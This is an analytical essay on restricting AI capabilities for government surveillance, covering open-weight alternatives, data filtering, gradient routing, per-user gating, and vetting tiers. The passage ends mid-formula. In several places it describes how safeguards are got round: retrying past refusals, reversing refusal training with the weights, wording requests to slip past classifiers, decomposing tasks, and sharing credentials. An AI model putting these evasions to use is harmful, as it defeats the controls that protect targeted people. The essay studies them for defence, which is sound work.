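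In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases are consistent with his claim, since nearly all the targets belong to groups that these governments have pursued for years. But cheaper surveillance can still let a government watch more people in those groups. A bureau that once had time only for a movement's leaders can now open files on its ordinary members, and the Chinese dossiers did include private citizens.

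### Moving to open-weight models

The surveillance operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None used its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos, so restricting only the most advanced models would not have affected them. A banned user could also switch to a replacement much less capable than the best model on the market.

Klein told Axios that some actors moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation that continued within weeks of a refusal. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same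 campaign.

That was an influence operation, but the user's other reports described AI-assisted monitoring and profiling of critics, mainly with open-weight models that the teams ran themselves. One report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not verify this. If it is true, these teams had alternatives, yet at least one member still went to the trouble of using ChatGPT, even if only for editing. American models must therefore have offered some advantage, perhaps better writing or convenience.

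How much a user gives up by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far such models trail closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag as the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open one that performs equally well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single capability index, on which the best open models released since January 2026 trailed by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its later results on narrower tests. CAISI, a US government testing centre, found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking.

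| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | CAISI, tested April 2026 |
| Overall, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI, 2026 |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
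| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

(The overall figure for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is the time since the release of GPT-5.2, which CAISI found to be similar.)

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. The lag could also grow. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, performed significantly below the newest closed models at hacking.

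The gap in capability between Claude and open-weight models was probably small for the operators in Anthropic's cases. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old, scored 149.9, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released that February, scored 152.6. The margins of error are wide enough that the three could be equally capable. Price is no obstacle to using open-weight models either. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long hacking test cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

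A user who runs an open model privately also escapes monitoring, bans and safety classifiers, because these all require the developer to control access. Refusal training still offers some protection, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Strict enforcement can therefore drive a surveillance unit to open models, where no company can observe it, but tolerating the unit in order to watch it would mean continuing to help it.

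None of these figures directly measures the three capabilities, and AISI warns against applying its results to anything other than hacking. The lag matters little for reading widely spoken languages, or for matching voices and analysing location records, which don't require a general model. It matters more for reading documents in languages with few speakers and for inferring people's routines from posts and photographs.

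Anthropic reports that models are consistently improving at finding people from fragments of information in its tests. If that continues, access controls on the newest closed models could delay a government's use of each improvement, probably by months, until an open model catches up.

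## Separating one capability inside a model

Unlike banning or monitoring users, removing an ability from the model itself still works after someone downloads the model, at least until someone trains the ability back in. A developer that could remove one ability could release the rest of the model openly, or keep the ability on its own servers for cleared customers. Removing just one ability is difficult because a language model does not store its abilities separately.

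### Why capabilities overlap

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms its input using large tables of numbers called parameters, or weights. In training, the software gives the model a piece of text, measures the error in its prediction of the next token, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Training on a page about viruses adjusts the same parameters as training on a page about cooking, so whatever the model learns about grammar or cause and effect from one page also helps it with the other. This sharing makes general models useful, but it also entangles their capabilities.

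Researchers often look for overlap by checking whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 configurations of leading models on 12 tests of subjects such as academic knowledge, coding and paid office work. Each configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear several times. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) report similar patterns. The last column of the table shows the percentage of variation in scores that a single general factor accounts for. This percentage would be 100 if one number per model predicted every result.

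| Source | Models or configurations | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The first two rows use scores from the same leaderboard, so they are not independent. More importantly, scores can rise together even if the abilities share no parameters. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Newer models tend to be better at everything because their developers used more data and computing power. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variation in the general factor.

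Some results also suggest that abilities can vary independently. Zhu found that several factors predicted scores on a left-out test better than a single factor did, but only with the simpler, linear prediction methods. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a coding test and a hard knowledge test had a correlation of just 0.04. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis that found a second factor, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and maths. Voice matching seems even less closely tied to general ability, since the newer Gemini 3 Flash did far worse at it than GPT-4o.

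A more direct test is to weaken one part of a model and see what gets worse. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) did this to 84 weight tables, one at a time, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Changes that lowered the model's confidence in correct answers about hazardous biology, chemistry or hacking tended to do the same for ordinary subjects such as philosophy and US history. This is better evidence of shared parameters than any leaderboard result, although it comes from one small model.

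### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training leaves the ability in place and teaches the model not to use it. The developer pairs requests that the model should decline with refusals, adds ordinary requests with normal answers, and trains the finished model on both. The method is cheap and can teach the model fine distinctions, such as the one GPT-4o learned between identifying a speaker from what is said and identifying one from the voice. But a user who finds the right wording may still get an answer, and a customer cleared to use the ability gets the same refusals as everyone else.

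Unlearning is meant to remove the ability from a finished model. A widely used method called RMU needs two collections of text, one to be forgotten and one to be retained. Training pushes the model's internal signals towards a random pattern when it reads text from the first collection, so that later layers receive little usable information, and keeps the signals as they were when it reads text from the second. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses RMU for comparison. Researchers have repeatedly found that people can often recover abilities after unlearning, so recent work concentrates on stopping the model from acquiring them.

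### Filtering the training data

The simplest way to prevent a model from learning a subject is to leave it out of the training data. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, while trying to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A small classifier first marked every token as medical or not. It used the words on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" could refer to a disease or a computer program.

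Filtering single tokens worked better than dropping whole documents, because medical sentences often appear on pages about something else. In the most effective version, a placeholder replaced each medical token. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model given one seven-thousandth of the training. When whole documents were dropped instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models did little better than guessing on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably change.

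Filtering can also make refusal training work better. After the same refusal training, the model with placeholders refused about twice as many health questions as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests noticeably more often. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because it only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. But the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not set different rules for the two. That would be a problem for surveillance, where a developer would need to allow some uses of each capability and refuse others.

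In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons from the training data of larger, 6.9-billion-parameter models. Software looked for suspicious keywords and, in one version, passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

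O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user put it in the prompt. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. To reconcile the conflicting results, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness.

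Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) notes that a biology classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* project catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. A looser filter would miss more hazardous documents, and a model can learn from very little text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scraps of French quoted in English documents.

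Filtering also produces only one set of abilities per training run, so a company that wanted to offer virology to some customers and nuclear physics to others would have to train a separate model for each group. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement for hosted models, in which everyone gets the filtered model and trusted users also get access to a database of the missing knowledge. This would not work for surveillance, because the customer usually brings the sensitive data.

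### Routing what the model learns

Gradient routing is an attempt to get several sets of abilities from one training run. The gradient is the list of adjustments that training calculates for the model's parameters. A developer can block some of these adjustments so that text on one subject changes only a reserved part of the model, and can then switch that part off.

The experiment closest to translation is by Shilov and colleagues, who used the method to remove a language. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish. Stories labelled as Spanish could change only the reserved parts, and the researchers set those parts to zero after training. This removed the model's ability in Spanish, and the model predicted English slightly less well than one trained on filtered data.

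The method also worked when some labels were missing. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabeled and could change any parameter. With the reserved parts off, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabeled amount. Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. This made the model slightly worse at other subjects, as if it had received about 5 percent less training.

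Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several capabilities at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to each layer for every capability that the developer may want to withhold. The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the large core network, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the small modules. Each switch $m_i$ is 1 or 0, and the core's switch, $m_1$, is always 1. If the modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code, a customer cleared only for virology gets $E_1(h_{\text{in}})+E_2(h_{\text{in}})$. The provider sets the switches, so nothing the customer types can change them.

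The label on each batch of training text determines which parts of the model run and which parts learn from it. The table gives the rules and the probabilities that Roland and colleagues used for their 800-million-parameter model.

| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, plus one random module 20% of the time | Every part that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core half the time |
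| Unlabelled | The core and all modules | Every part |

Occasionally running a random module trains the core to work with or without modules. Training the core on half of the virology text is a compromise, because a larger share makes the model better at virology but leaves more of that knowledge in the core, where the provider cannot switch it off.

To measure the result, Roland and colleagues compare each restricted model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. They take the restricted model's prediction error on papers in a field such as virology and find the point in training when the ordinary model had the same error.

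$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{\text{training the ordinary model needed to reach that error}}{\text{all the training the ordinary model received}}$$

If the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps and had the same error at step 60,000, the compute ratio is 0.6. An ideal gate would give a ratio of at least 1 for everything the customer may use and 0 for everything else. A ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model has 60 percent of the ability, because much of what an ordinary model learns early is general language that helps with any subject.

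The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics in separate modules. The table includes filtering, an unlearning method, and adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains afterwards while keeping the main model fixed.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Withheld topics (lower is better) |
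|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering, but neither method brought scores on the withheld topics near 0. Stories about aliens use mostly the same words and plots as other children's stories, so a model trained without any can still predict them fairly well. This is a mild form of entanglement, which even perfect filtering doesn't remove.

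The second test was more realistic. It trained the 800-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM and adapters both roughly matched filtering. Filtering needed five full training runs, one for the core alone and one for the core with each extra subject, while GRAM needed only one, which is the fivefold saving that Roland and colleagues report. The saving could be larger, because the four modules allow 16 on-off combinations and filtering would need a run for each. GRAM's virology score held up with all four modules on, whereas adapters generally did worse in combination.

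Removing half of the labels made the differences between the methods clearer. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general, so the core learned the withheld subjects anyway. Both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on those subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has started to specialise, similar unlabelled text mostly changes that module rather than the core, but they have not tested this explanation directly. The result matters because nobody has accurate labels for the whole web.

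Finally, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and withholding the other three subjects. As size increased, the withheld abilities became weaker relative to an ordinary model, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The gap probably grew because a small model mostly learns general language, while a large one also learns specialist facts that it cannot pick up from general text. The evidence is thin at 2 billion parameters and above, where they trained only one model per method. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion was also unexpectedly high, which they attribute to their choice of training settings.

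The GRAM researchers have not tried the method at the scale of the leading models, and building it into a commercial system would take a lot of engineering. They don't know whether the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would blur the separation. They measure prediction error, which may not fully reflect what a user can do with the model. For surveillance, the most serious limit is that, as they write, it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a withheld capability from permitted ones that overlap heavily with it.

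### Changing the settings for each user

GRAM requires the developer to plan the modules before training. Vanagas and colleagues instead adapt an existing model so that the provider can turn down parts of it for particular users. They approximate each large weight table $W$ as a product of two thinner ones, $W\approx BA$, and train the model to keep working when it uses only the first few columns of $B$ and the matching rows of $A$. The provider can then set each of the 84 tables in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B to one of ten levels, which gives $10^{84}$ possible combinations.

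A search program looks for a setting that makes the model fail questions in a forbidden field but still answer other questions correctly. With so many settings, some will look good by luck. The researchers therefore split every test in half, searched using only the first half, and measured the chosen settings once on the second half. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each restriction removed. The tests are multiple-choice, and guessing gives 25 percent accuracy.

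| Forbidden field | Unrestricted accuracy, second half | Drop on the first half | Drop on the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.1% | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 47.8% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Hacking | 41.6% | 3.4 | −1.0 |

On the unseen questions, the drop in accuracy halved for biology and fell by two-thirds for chemistry, and the model did slightly better at hacking with the restriction than without it. A user barred from hazardous biology would still get correct answers to about 61 percent of the biology questions, so these gates are too weak to rely on. Hacking was harder to suppress partly because the model could answer fewer of those questions to begin with. On the questions it could answer, hacking was about as hard to suppress as biology.

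Combining restrictions caused a different problem. On a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, no single restriction changed accuracy in four unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. The damage on Qwen3 was smaller. Suppose a model scores the right answer to a history question 1.0 higher than any wrong answer, and each of two restrictions reduces that margin by 0.6. Either restriction alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so the answer is still right, but both together reduce the margin to −0.2 and make the answer wrong. Vanagas and colleagues prove that there is no general limit on this combined damage, so two restrictions that do no harm separately could in theory ruin every answer together. A provider would therefore have to test each combination it planned to sell, and ten restrictions can form 1,023 combinations.

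Users can also get around the restrictions by working together. Someone barred from biology can pass a question to a colleague who is barred only from chemistry. Any access control that depends on who is asking has this weakness, and a security service with many employees could easily exploit it. The method also protects only hosted models, since anyone who holds the weights can restore the suppressed capabilities.

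### Private experts and secret keys

*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) is one of two other 2026 proposals that reserve extra abilities for authorised users. Many recent models have a large number of small networks, called experts, in each layer, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Huang and Singh add private experts and let the customer's authorisation, not the text of the request, determine which experts the router may pick. They tried 64 attacks, including some in which users pretended to be administrators. No private expert ran in the 96 cases where the system should have denied access.

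This proves that the access control works, but not that the private experts add a useful capability. Huang and Singh trained the private experts to use software tools. On one benchmark, these experts raised the share of tasks done correctly from 50.7 to 72.0 percent, but on another they did not improve the model's performance. Huang and Singh also stress that the method controls only what the developer adds, so the public part of the model may already have the ability the developer wants to restrict.

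*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case of weights that anyone can download. As released, the model has only public abilities. A secret key specifies how to rearrange about 5 percent of its parameters, and the rearranged model also has private abilities. The researchers trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters this way. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish and the smaller one recalled all 400 invented biographies it had been taught. Without the key, the larger model's Spanish did not improve and the smaller one recalled none.

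For a surveillance capability, the key would be a single point of failure. A provider can close an account on a model it hosts, but it could not recall a key that a police force had leaked or sold, because the weights would already be on other people's computers. The experiments are also very small, and the private abilities were taught from new material that the researchers could keep separate from the start. A key would not cleanly restrict an ability that a model picks up from ordinary text.

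### Voices, languages and people

Most of these experiments withheld a body of knowledge, such as medicine, virology or a programming language, and none withheld voice matching, document triage or inference about people. The rest of this section is therefore an extrapolation from the closest results.

Voice matching looks the easiest to isolate. General models are poor at it without specific training, and Li and colleagues showed that this training can go into a small set of added parameters. A company could provide those parameters only to cleared customers and give everyone else the model without them, much as Roland and colleagues did with adapters. Recognising celebrities by voice resembles the precise knowledge that filtering removes well, because it depends on recordings that link a voice to a name. A developer could leave those names out of the training data.

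Removing the ability to tell two unknown voices apart would be harder, because meeting transcription depends on it. Someone tracking a dissident could use the same ability by supplying a reference recording, so the model needs no stored knowledge of that person. Any removal that left meeting transcription intact would probably also leave a weak form of voice matching. A security service could instead use free software built for voice matching.

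In document analysis, a developer could isolate a model's ability to read a particular language, but probably not its ability to triage. The Spanish experiments suggest that one language can go into a separate part of a model, and software can label text by language much more reliably than by danger. But the test models were tiny and trained mostly on simple stories or web text. A large model might still learn a lot of Uyghur from quotations or from related languages such as Uzbek. A user could also translate the documents with another program and have the restricted model sort the English versions.

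Restricting access to a language module would shut out ordinary Uyghur users even if the module worked perfectly, and a police force might get official clearance more easily than a refugee. To withhold triage itself through gradient routing, the developer would need at least some training text that teaches a model to sort a minority's letters but not customer complaints. No such text exists, because both tasks use the same skills.

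Inference about people has the same problem and a second one. The clues are in the posts or photographs that the user supplies, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use information in the prompt. The model adds ordinary knowledge of the world. A developer would have to remove facts about traffic, weather, schools and slang for every city to prevent guesses like the one GPT-4 made from a hook turn. That would make the model worse for everyone, and the user could look up many of the missing facts.

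A developer might instead control which conclusions the model states. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal signals according to the user's permissions, so that an accountant and a doctor get different answers from the same hospital documents. Forbidden details appeared in at most 2.5 percent of the answers, but the researchers had defined in advance which fields each role could see. To protect someone's home address, the model would have to recognise when its answer would reveal it, even if the user asked only which bus the person probably takes to work.

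Locating photographs is the part of this capability that developers are most likely to be able to separate from the rest of the model. They can identify training images that come with coordinates and either leave them out or use them to train only a separate module. The model would still recognise the Eiffel Tower from captions, but it might be worse at locating an unremarkable street. Researchers could test this fairly easily by training the same small model with and without the coordinates and comparing how far each version's guesses are from the true locations.

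## Access tiers and vetting for restricted capabilities

A company that cannot remove one capability from a model can still screen requests for it and vet the people who send them. This depends on what Shevlane calls structured access, in which the company controls how people use the hosted model and stops them from copying or modifying it to escape those controls. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that make DNA to order. The customer receives the DNA, but the laboratory keeps the machine and screens each order in case someone wants to build a bioweapon.

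A developer that publishes a program but holds back some details, as Microsoft's researchers did with DialoGPT, cannot take back what it released if the program proves more harmful than expected. If it hosts the model instead, it can limit the number of queries, offer different capabilities to different users, and withdraw a capability later.

### One request from three users

A full gate around a hosted model has seven parts:

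1. Identity check: the user proves who they are, for example with a passport and a live selfie, or with a company's registration number.
2. Approved purpose: the user describes the work, and the company accepts or rejects it.
3. Permission tier: the company gives the account a level that determines which restricted capabilities it can use.
4. Safety classifier: the classifier flags requests and answers in restricted categories, and the system then checks the account's tier.
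5. Logging: the company keeps a record of what the user asked and received.
6. Review: software or staff search the records for signs that the user is doing something other than the approved work.
7. Revocation: the company withdraws the tier or closes the account.

A stricter classifier threshold stops more misuse but also blocks more honest users. Wybitul reports that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers wrongly refuse about 0.5 percent of queries. Classifiers also have to be fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they guard. An attacker can exploit this difference with a request that the model can interpret but the classifier cannot.

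Suppose a company restricts access to one narrow kind of document triage, sorting the writers of private messages by their politics. A user uploads 2,000 Arabic chat messages and asks which writers oppose the government.

An anonymous user has given only an email address, so the account has no tier. The classifier flags the request, and the system refuses it and lists the checks that would unlock it. Because translation is open to everyone, the user can still have the messages translated in small batches and then read the English. If the company closes the account, the user can open another.

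A journalist has messages from a leaked police file and wants to show whom the police were watching. The company has seen the journalist's passport and a letter from a newspaper, and has approved analyzing leaked documents as a purpose. The classifier flags the request, but the journalist's tier allows it, so the system answers. The company's log now holds a copy of the messages, which a hacker could steal or a court could order the company to hand over. A freelancer with no employer to write the letter might not have been approved.

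A police analyst has the same messages from seized phones. The police force has confirmed the analyst's job, and the approved purpose is investigating violent crime. The request passes, as the journalist's did, because the classifier can't tell whether the writers are suspected bombers or teachers planning a strike. A reviewer who reads a month of the analyst's requests may notice that they are all about unions and petitions, not crimes. The company can then revoke access, but the police already have the list. The gate therefore works best against anonymous users, even though they are less able than the police to arrest the people identified.

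### Wybitul's argument for checking users

A company that judges requests by their text alone has to give a vaccine researcher and a bioweapon maker the same answer if they send the same request. Wybitul calls this the dual-use dilemma and argues that access controls can resolve it. The company would refuse ambiguous requests by default and let users unlock them, one category at a time, by verifying their identity or credentials. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, would require an identity check, which existing services sell for less than $2 per user. Questions about the surface proteins of viruses would require a biosafety certificate. When the classifier's result is uncertain, the system could answer but log the exchange more closely.

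Wybitul's strongest point is that honest users whom models now refuse lose nothing if the company asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused. They can still accept the refusal, or they can get verified. Safety doesn't suffer either, as long as the checks keep out nearly all misusers.

The proposal would also make decomposition attacks harder, because users would need a credential even for the harmless-looking pieces of a forbidden project. But honest users would have to get verified for answers they now receive without verification. Experts would also have to identify pieces that dangerous work needs and ordinary work mostly doesn't. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for chemistry by listing the precursors of weapons as well as the weapons. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs, and document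 triage fits that description.

### What biology programmes ask of applicants

Biology has the most detailed frameworks for deciding who counts as a legitimate user. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out risk levels for tools, criteria for legitimate users, and ways to verify them, with stricter checks for riskier tools. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) describes a system modelled on the rules that banks follow against money laundering. The system verifies each researcher, makes an institution accountable for them, screens the genetic sequences that the tool produces, and monitors whether the researcher's behaviour over time fits their declared research. It needs identity checks so that users can be traced, and monitoring because a verified user can still drift into misuse.

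*BioFirewall* (2026) turns several of NTI's recommendations into working software. It combines a verdict on each biological design with the user's tier, and it blocks the most dangerous designs for users in every tier. It also compares requests within a session to catch users who assemble a dangerous design piece by piece, although its developers say this is not sufficient against new ways of disguising the pieces. The software has an interface for credential checks, but someone else has to carry them out. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well models refuse dangerous biology questions, reports that nobody has systematically deployed such checks for AI biosecurity. Users can share or fake credentials, and verifying a user's identity does not establish what they intend to do.

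Few developers of specialised tools have adopted any of these measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards.

The large AI companies have gone further. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organisations, and each one must:

- prove its identity and the applicant's authority to apply for it;
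- describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission;
- declare whether it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against untrustworthy insiders, and a named person who oversees access;
- report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours.

OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. Most of these conditions would suit a police force or an intelligence service, which has better insider controls than most universities. The condition about the institution's mission would not work the same way, because a political police force that asks for a list of dissidents is carrying out its mission, while a laboratory that asks how to make a virus more dangerous is usually departing from its own.

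### Microsoft's approval rules for faces and voices

Since 21 June 2022, Microsoft has required customers to register and get approval before using its cloud services to identify or verify faces, recognise celebrities in images, or perform any speaker recognition (Microsoft, 2022). Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get approval. Anyone could still use the software to detect whether a picture contained a face, so Microsoft was restricting specific surveillance capabilities rather than the whole service.

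For face recognition, Microsoft accepts only customers who work directly with its account teams, and it rejects forms sent from personal email addresses. Applicants choose a use from a list, and the approval covers only that use. Since June 2020, Microsoft has also forbidden face recognition "by or for" US police departments, but the ban does not cover police in other countries. Microsoft's *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition* sets similar registration rules for voices but mentions no police ban.

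Microsoft later paused all new registrations for speaker recognition. In August 2025, a volunteer moderator on its question site, replying to Khinevich's *Azure Real-Time diarization* (2025), wrote that the company would retire the service on 30 September 2025. An April 2026 copy of Microsoft's restricted list still includes speaker recognition, but that entry may be out of date.

Microsoft separated voice matching from diarisation (distinguishing the speakers in a recording) in its product, although the two rely on much the same technology. Khinevich, a developer, wanted meeting transcripts to show people's names instead of "Guest-1". The moderator said that diarisation would remain available but deliberately used no stored voice signatures, and suggested letting people claim a name the first time they spoke. This is enough for meeting minutes, but it won't find one person across a thousand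 tapped calls.

Microsoft also kept speaker recognition inside its Teams software, where meeting rooms can recognise employees who have enrolled their voices. Someone who wants to track a stranger cannot use it unless that person has enrolled, but can still download free voice-matching software, so the retirement probably inconvenienced app developers more than security services.

### Fable, Mythos and Trusted Access for Cyber

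General-purpose models now have tiers too. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had safeguards lifted in some areas and went to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed some risky questions about hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also be rerouted.

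Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair of models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and gives some indication of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. These averages don't show how much the effect varied between users. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, so the safeguards affected much of some scientists' work.

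Security workers apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | 2 weeks |
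| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A firm that tests other companies' security can qualify through a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.

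Some rules apply in every tier, including bans on extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic requires enrolled customers without an exemption to let it retain their data, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Customers also need separate approval to use the programme for their own clients. In one permitted arrangement, the clients never prompt the model and receive only finished work that the customer's staff have checked. This stops unapproved firms from gaining access through an approved one.

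*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a similar programme that OpenAI launched in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme is now called Daybreak. It has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier, open only to organisations, for authorised attacks and advanced research. Approved users get fewer refusals on some models, but OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires additional approval. The lower-refusal setting is off by default, and users have to turn it on for particular requests.

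Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants go through a government ID check and must protect their accounts with a physical security key, which makes it harder to steal or share a login. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the programme is not expected to prevent all misuse and that it works alongside other safeguards. Those safeguards can still stop an approved user's request, and OpenAI distinguishes blocks by an outside system from refusals by the model itself.

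### Applying the tiers to intelligence analysis

The main programmes cover the following capabilities.

| Company | Restricted capability | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Identifying and verifying faces | Limited Access |
| Microsoft | Speaker recognition | Limited Access, with retirement announced for September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity | Cyber Verification Program |
| Anthropic | Biology | Life Sciences Verification Program |
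| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | Daybreak |
| OpenAI | Biology | Trusted Access for Biology Research |

None of the programmes for general models covers voice matching, document triage or pattern-of-life inference. Anthropic states that its cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards and that its usage policy still applies in full. A police force with Red Team Access must therefore follow the same surveillance rules as any other customer.

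Voice matching would fit the existing design best, because the request comes with a recording and the company can leave the function out of a product, as Microsoft did with diarisation. Requests for the exact street in a photo are also fairly easy to recognise. Document triage would fit worst because its requests look like office work, whereas the subject is usually clear when someone asks for attack code or a more infectious virus.

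The classifier would therefore have to look for a pattern across many sessions. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a surveillance unit, and that in any session such a unit is twice as likely as an ordinary customer to sort people by their opinions. If the sessions are independent of one another, the odds that an account belongs to a surveillance unit after $n$ such sessions are

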